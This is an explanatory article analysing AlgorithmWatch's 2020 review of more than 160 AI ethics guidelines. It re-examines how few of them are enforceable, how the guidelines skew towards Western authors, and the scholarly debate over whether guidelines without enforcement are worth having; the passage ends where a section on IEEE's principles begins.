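# AlgorithmWatch's 2020 "paper tigers" review of AI ethics guidelines

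## What AlgorithmWatch counted and what it found

AI ethics guidelines are published documents, other than adopted laws, that set out how people should build or use artificial intelligence. Companies, ministries, professional associations, trade unions and a Vatican academy have all written them. They usually count as soft law, which courts don't enforce but which may still influence conduct or later legislation. In April 2020 the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch reviewed more than 160 of these documents, which it had collected in a public inventory. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reported that only ten had practical enforcement mechanisms, meaning procedures for detecting or punishing breaches. Haas and Gießler also asked whether guidelines that nobody can apply or enforce do more harm than having none.

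Lorena Jaume-Palasí, Lorenz Matzat, Matthias Spielkamp and Katharina Anna Zweig founded AlgorithmWatch to study and campaign on automated decision-making (ADM), the use of software to make or prepare decisions about people. The organisation prefers this term for much of what others call AI, and its inventory is correspondingly broad. Alongside documents on machine learning, it includes guidelines on big data and data ethics, some of which predate the AI boom, such as the 2014 *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*.

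AlgorithmWatch compiled its inventory in response to a rush of new guidelines. In April 2019, a European Commission group of 52 experts issued ethics guidelines for AI after more than nine months of work, according to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*. The OECD published its own in May, and the G20 leaders then adopted the OECD's version, according to cep's comparison of the two texts, *Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*. Google, Microsoft, SAP and Deutsche Telekom had published principles in 2018. Other researchers were also collecting guidelines, and a 2019 survey from ETH Zurich, *Artificial Intelligence*, covered 84 of them by the count in appliedAI's *ethical use of ai*. A full copy of AlgorithmWatch's list survives in Queen Mary University of London's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, a student project from early 2024. Of the 144 dated entries in that copy, 50 are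 from 2018 and 50 from 2019.

### Three counts of enforcement

AlgorithmWatch began compiling guidelines in April 2019 and soon published its first impressions on the launch page of its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*. It described almost all the documents as voluntary commitments and found "only three or four examples" with any sign of an oversight or enforcement mechanism. The page gave no total for the collection, so those examples can't be expressed as a share. The documents had similar content and shared the principles of transparency, non-discrimination, accountability and safety. Most were declarations, such as a promise that data sets will be free of bias, and few explained how to keep the promise. When AlgorithmWatch published an interim overview later that year, the list had grown to 83 entries, and it still criticized the lack of oversight.

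Veronika Thiel, who had done the searching, published the first proper tally in *Viel Lärm um Wenig* ("much ado about little"). She reported that by October 2019 she had found 109 entries from 95 actors. From the start, she had looked for texts that made clear how they would be put into practice. She argued that if a firm commits itself to ethical conduct, outsiders should be able to see how it ensures compliance, who supervises it, and what happens after a breach.

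Thiel did not hold every author to that standard, because some, such as a conference of data protection commissioners, can demand things of companies but cannot oblige them to comply. She therefore separated out the actors who might be able to set binding rules. There were 54 of them among the 95, which matches the sum of her 24 companies, 18 government bodies, 7 industry associations and 5 professional associations. She also considered the type of document. A pledge or an oath implies that somebody means to be bound by it, but she treated principles and guidelines as closer to statements of intent. Google's research arm, for example, had published ethical principles for software development without asking anyone to follow them, and Thiel saw no point in holding a company to a promise it had not made. She found only one government entry, from Canada, that went beyond a proposal.

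After this sorting she had 32 entries, from 30 actors, that ought to have had some kind of mechanism. Three had an evident one. Four more mentioned a supervisory structure but left its authority unclear. For the remaining 25 Thiel found nothing. The same few documents yield very different percentages:

| Entries counted | Out of the 32 that should have a mechanism | Out of all 109 |
|---|---|---|
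| Evident mechanism (3) | 9% | 3% |
| Evident or partial mechanism (7) | 22% | 6% |

Thiel gave both the 22% and the 6%. The 22% is arguably the more damaging figure, because it covers only organisations that had committed themselves on paper and were in a position to follow through. More than three quarters of those commitments came with no visible way of checking them. The 6% covers all 109 entries, most of which came from authors who had no power over anyone or had promised nothing, and an NGO's list of demands can hardly be faulted for lacking sanctions.

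The narrower figure of 22% is also uncertain. For 12 entries, mostly from companies and industry associations, Thiel could not tell whether the text was binding. If her 32 did not include these entries, and if all 12 were meant to be binding but had no enforcement mechanism, the share would fall from 22% (7 of 32) to 16% (7 of 44). She called her numbers provisional and announced a revised inventory for early 2020.

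The "paper tigers" article was based on that revision. Haas and Gießler returned to the broad denominator, and ten out of more than 160 is again about 6%. But AlgorithmWatch had redrawn its categories, so the two percentages measure somewhat different things and don't show that the rate of enforcement stayed the same while the list grew by half.

### What the labels record

Since April 2020, every entry in AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) has had one of three labels, which the inventory defines in its notes on method.

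- A *binding agreement* is a guideline whose issuer has the means or processes to sanction non-compliance. AlgorithmWatch has in mind particularly guidelines from government institutions and professional associations. It also includes certificates that the issuer can revoke, and companies with an ethics board or ombudsperson whom people can contact about a violation.
- A *voluntary commitment* is a clear guideline that an organisation or individual agrees to follow, with no stated consequence for breaking it. Codes of conduct and oaths belong here.
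- A *recommendation* is a guideline addressed to others, or one asking for measures that its issuer cannot carry out. An NGO's catalogue of demands is one example and an expert panel's report another.

The bar for "binding" is fairly low. An ombudsperson who can question a company's decision but not reverse it qualifies, and the issuer need never have used its sanctions. The definition also focuses on the issuer, whereas Thiel had asked whether a mechanism was evident for the particular entry. A professional body that can expel members therefore passes the 2020 test more easily than hers.

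AlgorithmWatch excluded adopted legislation. Laws are binding by definition, so including them would have made the categories redundant, and the organisation saw little use in comparing a company's guidelines with the outcome of a legislative process. It was more interested in the documents that accompany and influence such processes. This is a sensible choice for a study of soft law, but it means the count can't be used to judge how much legal control over AI existed in 2020.

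The labels indicate whether a document's issuer has some means of acting if somebody breaks the rules. They don't measure conduct, since a company may keep a voluntary commitment scrupulously and an association may never enforce its full disciplinary code. AlgorithmWatch also warns against using the labels to judge the quality or accuracy of a document's ethical positions.

### The eight binding agreements

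Haas and Gießler do not name their ten documents. The closest available substitute is the archived list in AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, where eight entries carry the binding label:

- ADEL, a French private-sector entry of 2018
- the Association for Computing Machinery's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017)
- Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (2019)
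- the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019)
- the National Research Council Canada's *Advisory Statement on Human Ethics in Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Research*, with 2017 in its title and 2019 as its listed date
- the principles of an organisation called reputable AI (undated)
- Telefónica's AI principles (2018)
- the White House's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020)

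The entries labelled binding vary widely. Canada's directive is an instruction from a government to its own departments, about as close to law as the inventory's rules allow. Google's entry is a committee that Google had already dissolved by the time of the review. The research council's text is advisory, according to its title. Telefónica's *Positioning Artificial Intelligence innovation ethics and regulation* (2023) matches the label, calling the company's principles "internally binding when designing, developing or using AI". But AlgorithmWatch's definition requires a named office with the power to question decisions, which is stronger evidence than a company's description of its own rules as binding.

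The statement from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, is the hardest to classify. Thiel put it among her 12 unclear entries in 2019. The wording suggested to her that the association was setting standards for its members, but she found no public reference to a mechanism behind it. A few months later, AlgorithmWatch labelled the statement a binding agreement.

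The text gives little support for that. The ACM US Public Policy Council's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) is two pages long and lists seven principles: awareness of bias, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. Much of it concerns people the association has no authority over. Regulators "should encourage" ways for individuals to question algorithmic decisions. Institutions that use algorithms "are encouraged" to explain their decisions and to publish the results of tests for discrimination. The statement specifies no consequences for anyone who ignores it.

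The association does have a procedure for enforcing its general *Code of Ethics*. Under ACM's published rules, anyone with a complaint against a member should normally file it within 180 days of the alleged violation. An inquiry follows. If the member contests the outcome, the association's council or, by agreement, a panel of three holds a hearing. Penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and the full council needs a three-quarters vote to impose one. Don Gotterbarn of the association's ethics committee said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that some members were disciplined or expelled under the earlier code of 1992, but "it didn't happen a lot".

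So the issuer can punish people, which may be why AlgorithmWatch chose the label; the database gives no reasons for individual entries. But the procedure belongs to a different document. An article in Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, lists three sets of policies that can lead to sanctions: those on publications, those on harassment at events, and the *Code of Ethics*. The algorithm statement is not among them, and its only link to the code is a remark that its principles are consistent with the code. A member who builds a discriminatory system arguably violates the code, and the statement could arguably help the ethics committee recognise this, but the penalty would fall on the member and not on the bank or ministry running the system. By AlgorithmWatch's own definitions, "recommendation" seems to fit better.

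AlgorithmWatch classified other professional societies differently. The three entries from IEEE, the large engineers' association, are all recommendations, although Thiel had expected its ethics initiative to oblige its members. Haas and Gießler single out IEEE as a failure because Facebook, Google and Twitter employ many of its members but do not implement its guidelines. The ethical guidelines of the German Society of Informatics appear as a voluntary commitment. Three societies of technical professionals therefore have three different labels. Because there are only eight or ten binding entries in all, classifying one entry differently changes that count by a tenth or more.

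### Recounting the list

The rest of the list is easier to check. The archived page displays 157 entries under a heading that promises 167, and they comprise 8 binding agreements, 41 voluntary commitments and 108 recommendations. The Queen Mary copy has all 167. The ten entries missing from the archived page are seven recommendations and three voluntary commitments, which brings the full totals to 8, 44 and 115. netidee's *Ethical Frameworks* (2022), a blog post on AI and women's rights, gives exactly these numbers, and Wenink, in *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, also reports eight binding agreements among 167. By sector the full list divides as follows:

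| Sector | Binding agreement | Voluntary commitment | Recommendation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private sector | 4 | 22 | 15 | 41 |
| Government | 3 | 3 | 36 | 42 |
| Civil society | 0 | 6 | 33 | 39 |
| All others | 1 | 13 | 31 | 45 |
| Total | 8 | 44 | 115 | 167 |

Haas and Gießler wrote that companies, governments and civil society were about equally represented, that the private sector relied heavily on voluntary commitments, and that state actors mainly made recommendations. The list supports all three claims. Voluntary commitments make up 22 of the 41 company entries, and recommendations make up 36 of the 42 government entries. (On the incomplete archived page, the figures are 20 of 38 and 34 of 40.) Companies wrote half of the voluntary commitments on the list.

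The company majority is slim, however. Fifteen company entries are recommendations, including guides from consultancies such as PwC and Accenture and advice for developers from Google and IBM. Across the whole list, 69% of entries are recommendations and 26% are voluntary commitments. On the 2019 launch page, by contrast, almost everything was a voluntary commitment. New entries may explain part of the difference. More probably, "voluntary" meant "not binding" in 2019, and only the revised scheme separated self-imposed promises from advice to others.

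The sector assignments are also debatable. AlgorithmWatch lists the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines under civil society and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence under academia, while the ETH Zurich survey classifies the Icelandic institute as a research institution and the Japanese society as a professional association. AlgorithmWatch also lists OpenAI's charter under civil society. Reclassifying a few such entries would not change the contrast between companies and governments.

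AlgorithmWatch's published totals differ. The article gives more than 160 guidelines, the database 167, and the notes on method 173. The article also counts ten documents with enforcement mechanisms, while the database has eight, and the reason is unclear. AlgorithmWatch may have removed or relabelled two entries, or Haas and Gießler may have counted mechanisms that do not match the database's label. Three documents also appear twice under different issuers or spellings: an Internet Society policy paper, the French AI strategy by Cédric Villani's mission, and a paper on gender inclusion. These discrepancies have little effect on the overall result, since the share of guidelines with enforcement mechanisms is 5% using eight of 167 and 6% using ten of 160. Excluding the ACM statement as well would lower it to 4%.

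The denominator matters far more, as it did for Thiel. Without the 115 recommendations, 52 entries remain, and the eight binding agreements are 15% of them. Some of those 115 were never plausible candidates for enforcement. They include a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a *New York Times* piece on the search for ground rules and a report forecasting malicious uses of AI. "Only ten of more than 160" accurately describes the inventory, but it overstates how often promises failed because it counts texts that contain no promises.

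It is harder to establish how well the collection represents AI ethics guidelines in general. In *Launch of our ‘AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory’*, AlgorithmWatch acknowledged that the collection was incomplete, partly because the team lacked the languages to find more, and asked readers to send in what was missing. The result depends on who knew of the project and wrote in. A later review, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), covered 200 documents. Haas and Gießler classified the guidelines themselves, and the notes on method mention no second reader checking their labels. They could judge only what issuers had made public, so they would have missed an effective internal procedure that a company had not published.

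AlgorithmWatch ran the inventory without dedicated funding. Its attempts to crowdsource the upkeep failed, and in April 2024 it stopped taking submissions and left the list online as an archive. No entry is dated after 2020. The count therefore covers only the guidelines that a small German team and its correspondents could find and read by spring 2020, the overwhelming majority of them from Europe and the United States.

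## Where the guidelines came from and who was missing

Haas and Gießler's other main finding was that most of the guidelines came from members of the OECD, an organisation made up largely of rich democracies. The global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, was poorly represented. Their article gives no numbers for this, but every entry in the inventory has a country label, so readers can count the guidelines from each country.

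| Label | Archived page | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, including EU bodies | 72 (46%) | 75 (45%) |
| United States | 42 (27%) | 44 (26%) |
| Canada | 6 (4%) | 6 (4%) |
| International | 23 (15%) | 25 (15%) |
| Elsewhere | 14 (9%) | 17 (10%) |
| Total | 157 | 167 |

Europe and the United States account for 71% of the full list, and for 84% of the 142 entries that have a geographic label rather than "international". Germany (20 entries) and the United Kingdom (19) together have more than twice as many as all the countries outside Europe and North America combined. Those countries are Japan and China with four each, South Korea and Singapore with two each, and Australia, New Zealand, India, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa with one each.

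Only nine of the 142 entries come from outside the OECD, counting EU bodies as inside it. Three of those nine are from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are wealthy. That leaves six from the global South: four from China, one from India and one from South Africa. The South African entry, a series of topical guides by the Policy Action Network, is the only one from Africa.

The archived page makes the imbalance look slightly worse than it was. It lacks ten entries, four of which come from outside Europe and North America, including two of the four Chinese ones. It also has no Latin American guideline, whereas AlgorithmWatch's full list has one, a 2019 declaration of ethics by the organisation IA Latam. AlgorithmWatch labelled the declaration "international", which may be why Corrêa and colleagues state that the inventory lists nothing from Latin America.

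Several other labels are doubtful. AlgorithmWatch files a United Nations University paper on data marginalisation under China and one of three UNESCO documents under France. It puts DeepMind and the software company Sage under the United States, although the ETH Zurich survey treats both as British. The duplicated paper on gender inclusion is Swiss in one entry and international in the other. Most of these choices only move documents within the rich world. The "international" label has a larger effect. It covers a joint statement by European and North American radiology societies, a proposal by Audi, BMW, Daimler and other car companies, and a Council of Europe charter on AI in courts, so the Western share is probably higher than 71%.

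### Few authors, or a narrow search?

Perhaps few institutions outside rich countries were writing such documents or had much say in them, or perhaps AlgorithmWatch didn't find the ones they wrote. AlgorithmWatch admitted language gaps and suspected that it had also missed guidelines that weren't widely announced. The review's acknowledgements name 28 contributors, including a founder of the organisation.

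Two academic reviews can be used to check AlgorithmWatch's. The earlier is *Artificial Intelligence*, the ETH Zurich survey by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena. They followed a search protocol adapted from systematic reviews in medicine and accepted documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. They found 27 documents through four web pages that collected links to AI principles, 28 through Google searches for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and 17 through the references in those documents. They kept watching for new guidelines until 23 April 2019 and added another 12, for a total of 84. Of these, 35 came from Europe and 20 from the United States. African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations.

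Corrêa and colleagues thought that sample too small and objected to selecting guidelines by their prominence, as some earlier reviewers had done. Their own 200 documents, in a review that appeared in a journal in 2023, come from 37 countries. They began with two public collections, removed duplicates and then searched the web for more, in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. Team members each coded a share of the documents, and one person then went through all 200 to make the coding consistent. The regional pattern barely moved:

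| | AlgorithmWatch, full list | Jobin and colleagues | Corrêa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 167 | 84 | 200 |
| United States | 44 (26%) | 20 (24%) | 58 (29%) |
| United Kingdom | 19 (11%) | 14 (17%) | 24 (12%) |
| Germany | 20 (12%) | 3 (4%) | 20 (10%) |
| Japan | 4 (2%) | 4 (5%) | 8 (4%) |
| China | 4 (2%) | 0 | 11 (5.5%) |
| Latin America | 1 (1%) | 0 | 7 (3.5%) |

The three counts point the same way, but they overlap heavily, so they are weaker evidence than three independent counts would be. Corrêa and colleagues started from two collections, one of which was AlgorithmWatch's full inventory of 167 entries, so it could have supplied most of their 200 documents. Jobin and colleagues ran their own search, but a comparison of titles suggests that about nine in ten of their documents are also in the inventory. Neither academic team could read Chinese, Japanese, Arabic or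 Hindi, and all six Google phrases in the ETH Zurich search were in English, so both teams would have missed a guideline available only in Chinese.

The overlap also affects the comparison of how many documents are binding. Corrêa and colleagues found that 98% of their documents contained non-binding guidance and 4.5% (nine documents) proposed legally binding rules; a document could do both. The 4.5% is close to the 5% of entries that AlgorithmWatch labels binding, but it doesn't confirm that figure. Corrêa and colleagues checked whether a text proposed mandatory requirements or prohibitions, while AlgorithmWatch checked whether the issuer could punish a breach. Only governments can make binding law, so it may be fairer to count government documents alone, but even among those the share was just 18.7%. Two thirds of the documents proposing binding rules came from Canada, Germany and the United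 Kingdom.

Which of the two explanations fits better varies by region, and Germany shows how much the searcher's location can matter. Fourteen of Germany's 20 entries in the inventory have German titles, including papers by trade unions and a consumer federation. Jobin and colleagues could also read German, yet they found three German documents and 14 British ones. Some of the gap comes from scope and timing, because AlgorithmWatch also included texts on big data and kept collecting for another year. But a Berlin organisation with German-speaking readers would naturally hear about German documents first. Corrêa and colleagues probably inherited some of these extra German documents when they took over the list.

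The case that the search missed guidelines is strongest for China. No title in the inventory is in Chinese, Japanese or Korean, and one of the Japanese government reports appears in an unofficial English translation. The inventory seems to include Asian guidelines mainly when somebody had translated them into English, and not always then. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, had an ethical framework by 2018, which Corrêa and colleagues quote in English, but the inventory doesn't include it. They point out that China published about 102,000 AI papers in 2019 and the United States about 74,000, although their own sample has five times as many American guidelines as Chinese ones. They reject the idea that China and India were ignoring AI ethics, and suspect language barriers among other causes.

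Latin America is a better test of the other explanation. Most of the team worked at a university in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and could search in Portuguese and Spanish. Corrêa told Lab Manager, in *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*, that they had looked for documents from Asia, Latin America and Africa because earlier work centred on Europe and North America. They found seven from Latin America, three of them Brazilian. This is more than AlgorithmWatch had, though some may have been published after its cut-off. Still, the team was well placed to find Latin American guidelines, so the low count is fairly good evidence that there weren't many to find.

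Some Latin American groups were trying to shape guidelines that others had written. In May 2019 the Argentine civil rights organisation ADC answered a consultation by the international conference of data protection commissioners on its declaration about AI. ADC's *Ética y protección de datos en la inteligencia artificial* (2019) presents the reply as a chance to bring in perspectives from the global South, particularly Latin America. AlgorithmWatch's inventory includes the commissioners' declaration but not ADC's reply. The reply arguably didn't belong there, since it comments on a guideline instead of setting one out, but AlgorithmWatch did accept demands and policy papers from NGOs elsewhere.

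Language explains much less of the shortage of guidelines from Africa and India. Many African governments publish in English or French, India's publishes in English, and all three teams could read English. Yet India has one entry in the inventory and one document among the 200. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that the African debate took forms they weren't looking for. Drawing on a review by Kiemde and Kora, they mention academic papers on AI ethics in Africa, a national AI strategy in Mauritius, and data protection and privacy laws in 17 of the African Union's 55 member states. AlgorithmWatch left out adopted laws, so a country that passed a data protection act but issued no AI principles would not appear in its list.

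The regional imbalance is real, but the inventory can't measure its size. The search probably missed many documents in China, while Latin America seems to have produced few. The evidence for Africa is thin, and the inventory may list few African documents partly because it collected only one kind of text.

### Why the imbalance matters

Gupta and Heath (2020) argue in *AI ethics groups are repeating one of society’s classic mistakes* that a guideline written in, say, Brussels often won't serve people in Lagos well, although in principle it could. Both worked at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Their article appeared in MIT Technology Review and does not cite AlgorithmWatch.

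They argue that "fairness", "privacy" and "bias" mean different things in different places, and that people's expectations depend on their political and economic circumstances. The risks of AI also vary. A group that ignores these differences may write global standards that are meaningless in much of the world or, worse, entrench existing biases. Their example is Facebook in Myanmar, where in 2018 the company was slow to act on misinformation that led to human rights abuses. An assessment that Facebook paid for put part of the blame on its community guidelines and moderation policies, which did not address the country's political and social realities.

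The example concerns content moderation rather than an AI ethics guideline, but it is relevant to AlgorithmWatch's complaint about enforcement. Facebook was fully able to enforce its own rules. Stronger sanctions would not have helped much if those rules did not fit the country.

Most of Gupta and Heath's evidence is about which regions are represented. UNICEF's expert group on AI for children had no representatives from the Middle East, Africa or Asia, the regions where most children live. The new Global AI Ethics Consortium had no founding members from institutions in the Middle East, Africa or Latin America. Gupta and Heath connect this with AI research, where authors in East Asia, North America or Europe wrote 86% of conference papers in 2018. These figures don't show that people from the missing regions would have written anything different.

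Corrêa and colleagues found the same five leading principles in North American and European documents. In Asia only the fifth differed, with doing good and avoiding harm (74%) narrowly ahead of accountability (70%). On this evidence, a wider range of authors would hardly change which principles the guidelines list, though the definitions of those principles vary more. Corrêa and colleagues give an example about privacy from an earlier review by Fjeld and colleagues. A 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards mentions that AI can obtain more information from people than they consented to share, while an Indian government discussion paper calls for the public to become aware enough to consent properly.

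Jobin and colleagues found much the same within their mostly Western sample. More than half of the documents mentioned transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy, but they differed on what these required and how to put them into practice. Jobin and colleagues call this "global convergence", a strong phrase given that none of the 84 documents came from an African or South American country. But they also warn that richer countries were shaping the debate more than others, with some neglect of local knowledge and cultural pluralism.

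### Wider participation since 2020

More governments have taken part since AlgorithmWatch stopped counting. On 23 November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI by acclamation. In August 2024, ministers and senior officials from 17 Latin American and Caribbean countries met in Colombia and issued MinTIC's *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias para la Gobernanza* (2024), a text on governing AI and teaching people about it. It continued a regional process that began with an earlier ministerial summit on AI ethics.

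National documents have followed. The OECD's online collection of policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations includes the *Declaración de Santiago para promover una inteligencia artificial ética en América Latina* and Peru's AI strategy for 2026 to 2030. AlgorithmWatch's full list names 27 countries. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the OECD collects national strategies and other policies as well as ethical principles. Neither measures how much influence a country had, since a government can vote for a UNESCO text that others drafted.

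Venezuela's science ministry, MINCYT, drew up its own code. The *Codigo de Etica de Inteligencia Artificial de la Republica Bolivariana* (2026) reviews international and national work on AI ethics before setting out nine principles. Most of them, such as fairness, security, privacy and transparency, would have been familiar in 2019. Environmental responsibility is less usual, since only 14 of the 84 guidelines in the ETH Zurich survey mentioned sustainability.

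## Whether guidelines without enforcement are worth having

The "paper tigers" review reached researchers more than the general public, and no major newspaper seems to have covered it. CEPIS, the European federation of computing societies, repeated the ten-document count in a short notice, *Analysis calls for practical approach to regulate ethical aspects of AI*, and recommended the inventory as a "handy repository". It altered the finding slightly by saying that the ten documents contained concrete proposals for enforcement, whereas Haas and Gießler had counted actual mechanisms.

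In 2024, a team reviewing practical tools for ethical AI in health cited AlgorithmWatch's count of guidelines to show why principles needed translating into practice. The OECD's catalogue of such tools had 703 entries by then, but fewer than a third of the tools in one survey covered how to evaluate their success.

Other researchers have used AlgorithmWatch's inventory of guidelines. Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 major guidelines and checked his search against the 2019 inventory, where he found three he had missed. De Laat (2021), in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, used the inventory as one of several sources to identify companies with AI principles. AlgorithmWatch thanks de Laat as a contributor to the inventory.

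In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) looked more closely at 16 guidelines from the inventory that were written by public bodies or addressed to them. Loi worked at the University of Zurich, and Spielkamp is one of AlgorithmWatch's founders. By their definition, accountability requires that somebody is responsible for a decision, that somebody outside the organisation that made it is entitled to ask for reasons and get truthful answers, and that somebody can impose a sanction.

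The 16 documents were fairly clear about responsibility and gave plenty of advice on testing and risk assessment, but they were much vaguer about what auditors may demand and what auditors are liable for. Loi and Spielkamp favour audits based in law, in which auditors would have a right to truthful answers and the state could punish both auditors and the organisations they audit. This is a higher standard than the inventory's "binding" label, which doesn't require such a right.

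### The case against

Critics object first to the wording of the guidelines. Most of those that Haas and Gießler reviewed were vague, and often combined principles without a clear idea of how to apply them. *The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) gives an example from the Montréal Declaration, a Canadian guideline that promotes the well-being of all sentient creatures. Information technology helps people communicate and do business, but it also adds to carbon emissions that harm other creatures, and a developer can't tell from the word "well-being" how to weigh one against the other. A company can therefore define the term to suit a product it has already designed and still claim to follow the principle.

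A company that breaks a promise of this kind also faces few consequences. Thiel cites Apple, which belongs to the Partnership on AI, a coalition whose members commit to working to protect privacy. Apple employees listened to people's requests to its voice assistant, Siri, for quality control, without asking the users for explicit consent. By Thiel's account, the company stopped only when it faced the threat of a class action.

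Thiel rejects the excuse that software companies need time to catch up with new ethical demands. Corporate social responsibility, the idea that companies owe society more than literal compliance with the law, covered discrimination and privacy long before the AI boom. She dates the UN Global Compact, a set of principles for businesses, to 1999. In her view, investors' desire for quick profits is an obstacle to AI ethics, as it was to those earlier efforts. Even a well-meaning start-up is under the same pressure as a clothing manufacturer. She therefore calls for an ethics seal, and suggests rules like those for medical devices wherever software can seriously affect people's lives.

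Hagendorff asks whether guidelines influence decisions in AI development and answers, "No, most often not." Developers rarely receive systematic training in ethics or the power to raise concerns, and skipping ethics saves time. He relies partly on an experiment in which reading the ACM's code of ethics made no significant difference to developers' answers. Munn adds an interview study at five companies, in which everyone interviewed considered ethics important but said their development work did not take it into account. The sample is small, but the result is what the critics would predict.

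Munn's example of a toothless body is Google's 2019 advisory council, which could not veto projects. AlgorithmWatch lists the same council as a binding agreement, so its count of enforceable guidelines is too high by the critics' standards.

The most serious charge is that guidelines discourage binding law. Hagendorff argues that companies use them to suggest to legislators that the industry can govern itself. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, writes that the word "ethics" has been "weaponized" in support of deregulation and self-regulation. Using ethical language to deflect criticism or avoid regulation without changing conduct is usually called ethics washing. Parviainen, in *Big Tech’s Capitalization of AI Ethics*, extends the criticism to universities, whose ethics labs supply a "virtue economy" whose buyers are large technology companies.

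### From useless to harmful

A guideline is useless if everyone would have behaved the same way without it, but it is harmful only if it makes something worse. Haas and Gießler ask whether guidelines might do harm, but their review offers no direct evidence, since its labels don't track what companies or legislators did afterwards.

Munn claims that guidelines are harmful because money and expertise are limited, so guidelines take resources away from better work, such as audits or standard documents recording how a data set was made. This holds only if the same people and funds would otherwise have gone into that work. Munn doesn't show this, and a company that dropped its guidelines might just as easily spend the money on advertising. The two kinds of work can also support each other, as when Loi and Spielkamp used guidelines to work out what a proper audit would need.

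The argument that guidelines delay legislation is more plausible, but it partly conflicts with the claim that guidelines are useless. A guideline can delay a law only if politicians take it seriously, so critics who make both claims must believe that guidelines influence politicians but not engineers. That could be true, since a politician may see the announcement but never the product, but it needs evidence. Hagendorff makes the argument without naming a bill that a guideline delayed. Munn mentions Uber and Airbnb, but those companies got ahead of regulators by expanding quickly, not by publishing principles.

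### The case for

AlgorithmWatch itself made one of the main arguments for guidelines without enforcement. When it launched the inventory in 2019, it wrote that an organisation's vow to follow ethics guidelines was "not meaningless", because employees, advocacy groups and academics could try to hold the organisation to it. It added that the organisation bore the burden of proof, and that without any governance mechanism outsiders could fairly assume the vow was window-dressing.

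Because of the partnership's tenets, Thiel could accuse Apple of breaking its word as well as of invading people's privacy. But by her account, a public outcry and the threat of a lawsuit changed the company's practice, and both could have happened without the tenets. She acknowledges that public pressure has done much to improve working conditions in other industries, so her comparison with corporate social responsibility isn't wholly discouraging.

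According to Loi and Spielkamp, the public can punish a private company mainly through its reputation, so this kind of pressure creates accountability only if a good reputation depends on keeping good control of the company's systems. If a company can earn that reputation with the pledge alone, the public loses its means of punishment. Hagendorff's example of successful pressure is Google's withdrawal from the military project Maven after its employees protested. He doesn't say that the protesters relied on a guideline, though, and he suspects that fear for the company's reputation played a part.

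Lundgren (2023), in *In defense of ethical guidelines*, replies to Munn. He agrees that guidelines are toothless in isolation but regards enforcement as a separate task. Legislators could pass a law and leave the details to guidelines. A company could also make a legally binding declaration that it follows a particular guideline, and would then be liable if it didn't. Lundgren also offers the CE mark as a model, which manufacturers use to certify that their own products meet EU standards. This example arguably helps the critics, because EU law backs the mark and authorities can take falsely marked products off the market.

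Lundgren is more convincing on vagueness. Suppose a bank uses software to predict which borrowers will default, and two groups of borrowers default at different rates. Unless its predictions are perfect, the software generally can't both give scores that mean the same probability of default in each group and make errors equally often in each. Both are sensible measures of fairness, and which matters more depends on the situation, so a guideline that fixed one for every use would often be wrong. Lundgren would keep "fairness" as the general principle and require developers to choose a measure, apply it and disclose their choice.

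He illustrates this approach with a set of more than 70 requirements from a research project called SHERPA. One concerns the trade-off between a system's performance and how well people can explain its results. Accuracy may matter more in healthcare, while explanations matter more in policing because officers have to justify what they do. A developer can act on this advice, which is much more specific than a commitment to transparency.

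Lundgren co-wrote the SHERPA requirements, and he draws most of his detailed examples from them while accusing Munn of cherry-picking. The examples show that a guideline can be specific, which answers Munn's suggestion that putting principles into practice may be impossible, but not that most guidelines are specific. Lundgren also points out that many guidelines already include Munn's own proposals, such as transparency and auditing, and that 73 of the 84 documents in the ETH Zurich survey mention transparency. This is a fair point about originality, but a document that calls for audits isn't evidence that anyone carries them out.

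The two researchers behind the "paper tigers" article also wrote a background essay in AlgorithmWatch's inventory. In the essay, however, they warn readers not to underestimate guidelines, arguing that they shape the expectations and goals of people who develop technology. For instance, companies and institutions now discuss algorithmic bias almost by default when they introduce an AI system. The essay doesn't establish that guidelines caused this, and news reports about discriminatory software may have had more influence.

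The essay also uses Bietti's term "ethics bashing" for the dismissal of philosophical work on technology as too abstract and as an obstacle to political regulation. Bietti rejects both ethics washing and ethics bashing, and defends moral philosophy as a way of judging between competing policies. This is hardly a defence of guidelines, since someone can value moral philosophy and still think a company's list of principles worthless. Lundgren similarly notes that Munn attacks AI ethics in his title, but that his arguments concern guidelines. Harcourt (2026) warns critics in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that criticism of AI can become a way for people to obscure their own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

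### The exchange over IEEE's principles

In 2019, AlgorithmWatch asked three companies and the engineers' association IEEE about enforcement. IEEE had spent almost three years on *Ethically Aligned Design*, a treatise of about 300 pages intended as a "key reference for the work of technologists". Its first edition came out that spring. Kayser-Bril's *Ethical guidelines issued by engineers' organization fail to gain traction* describes what happened when AlgorithmWatch asked Facebook, Google and Twitter how they planned to implement the treatise's principles.

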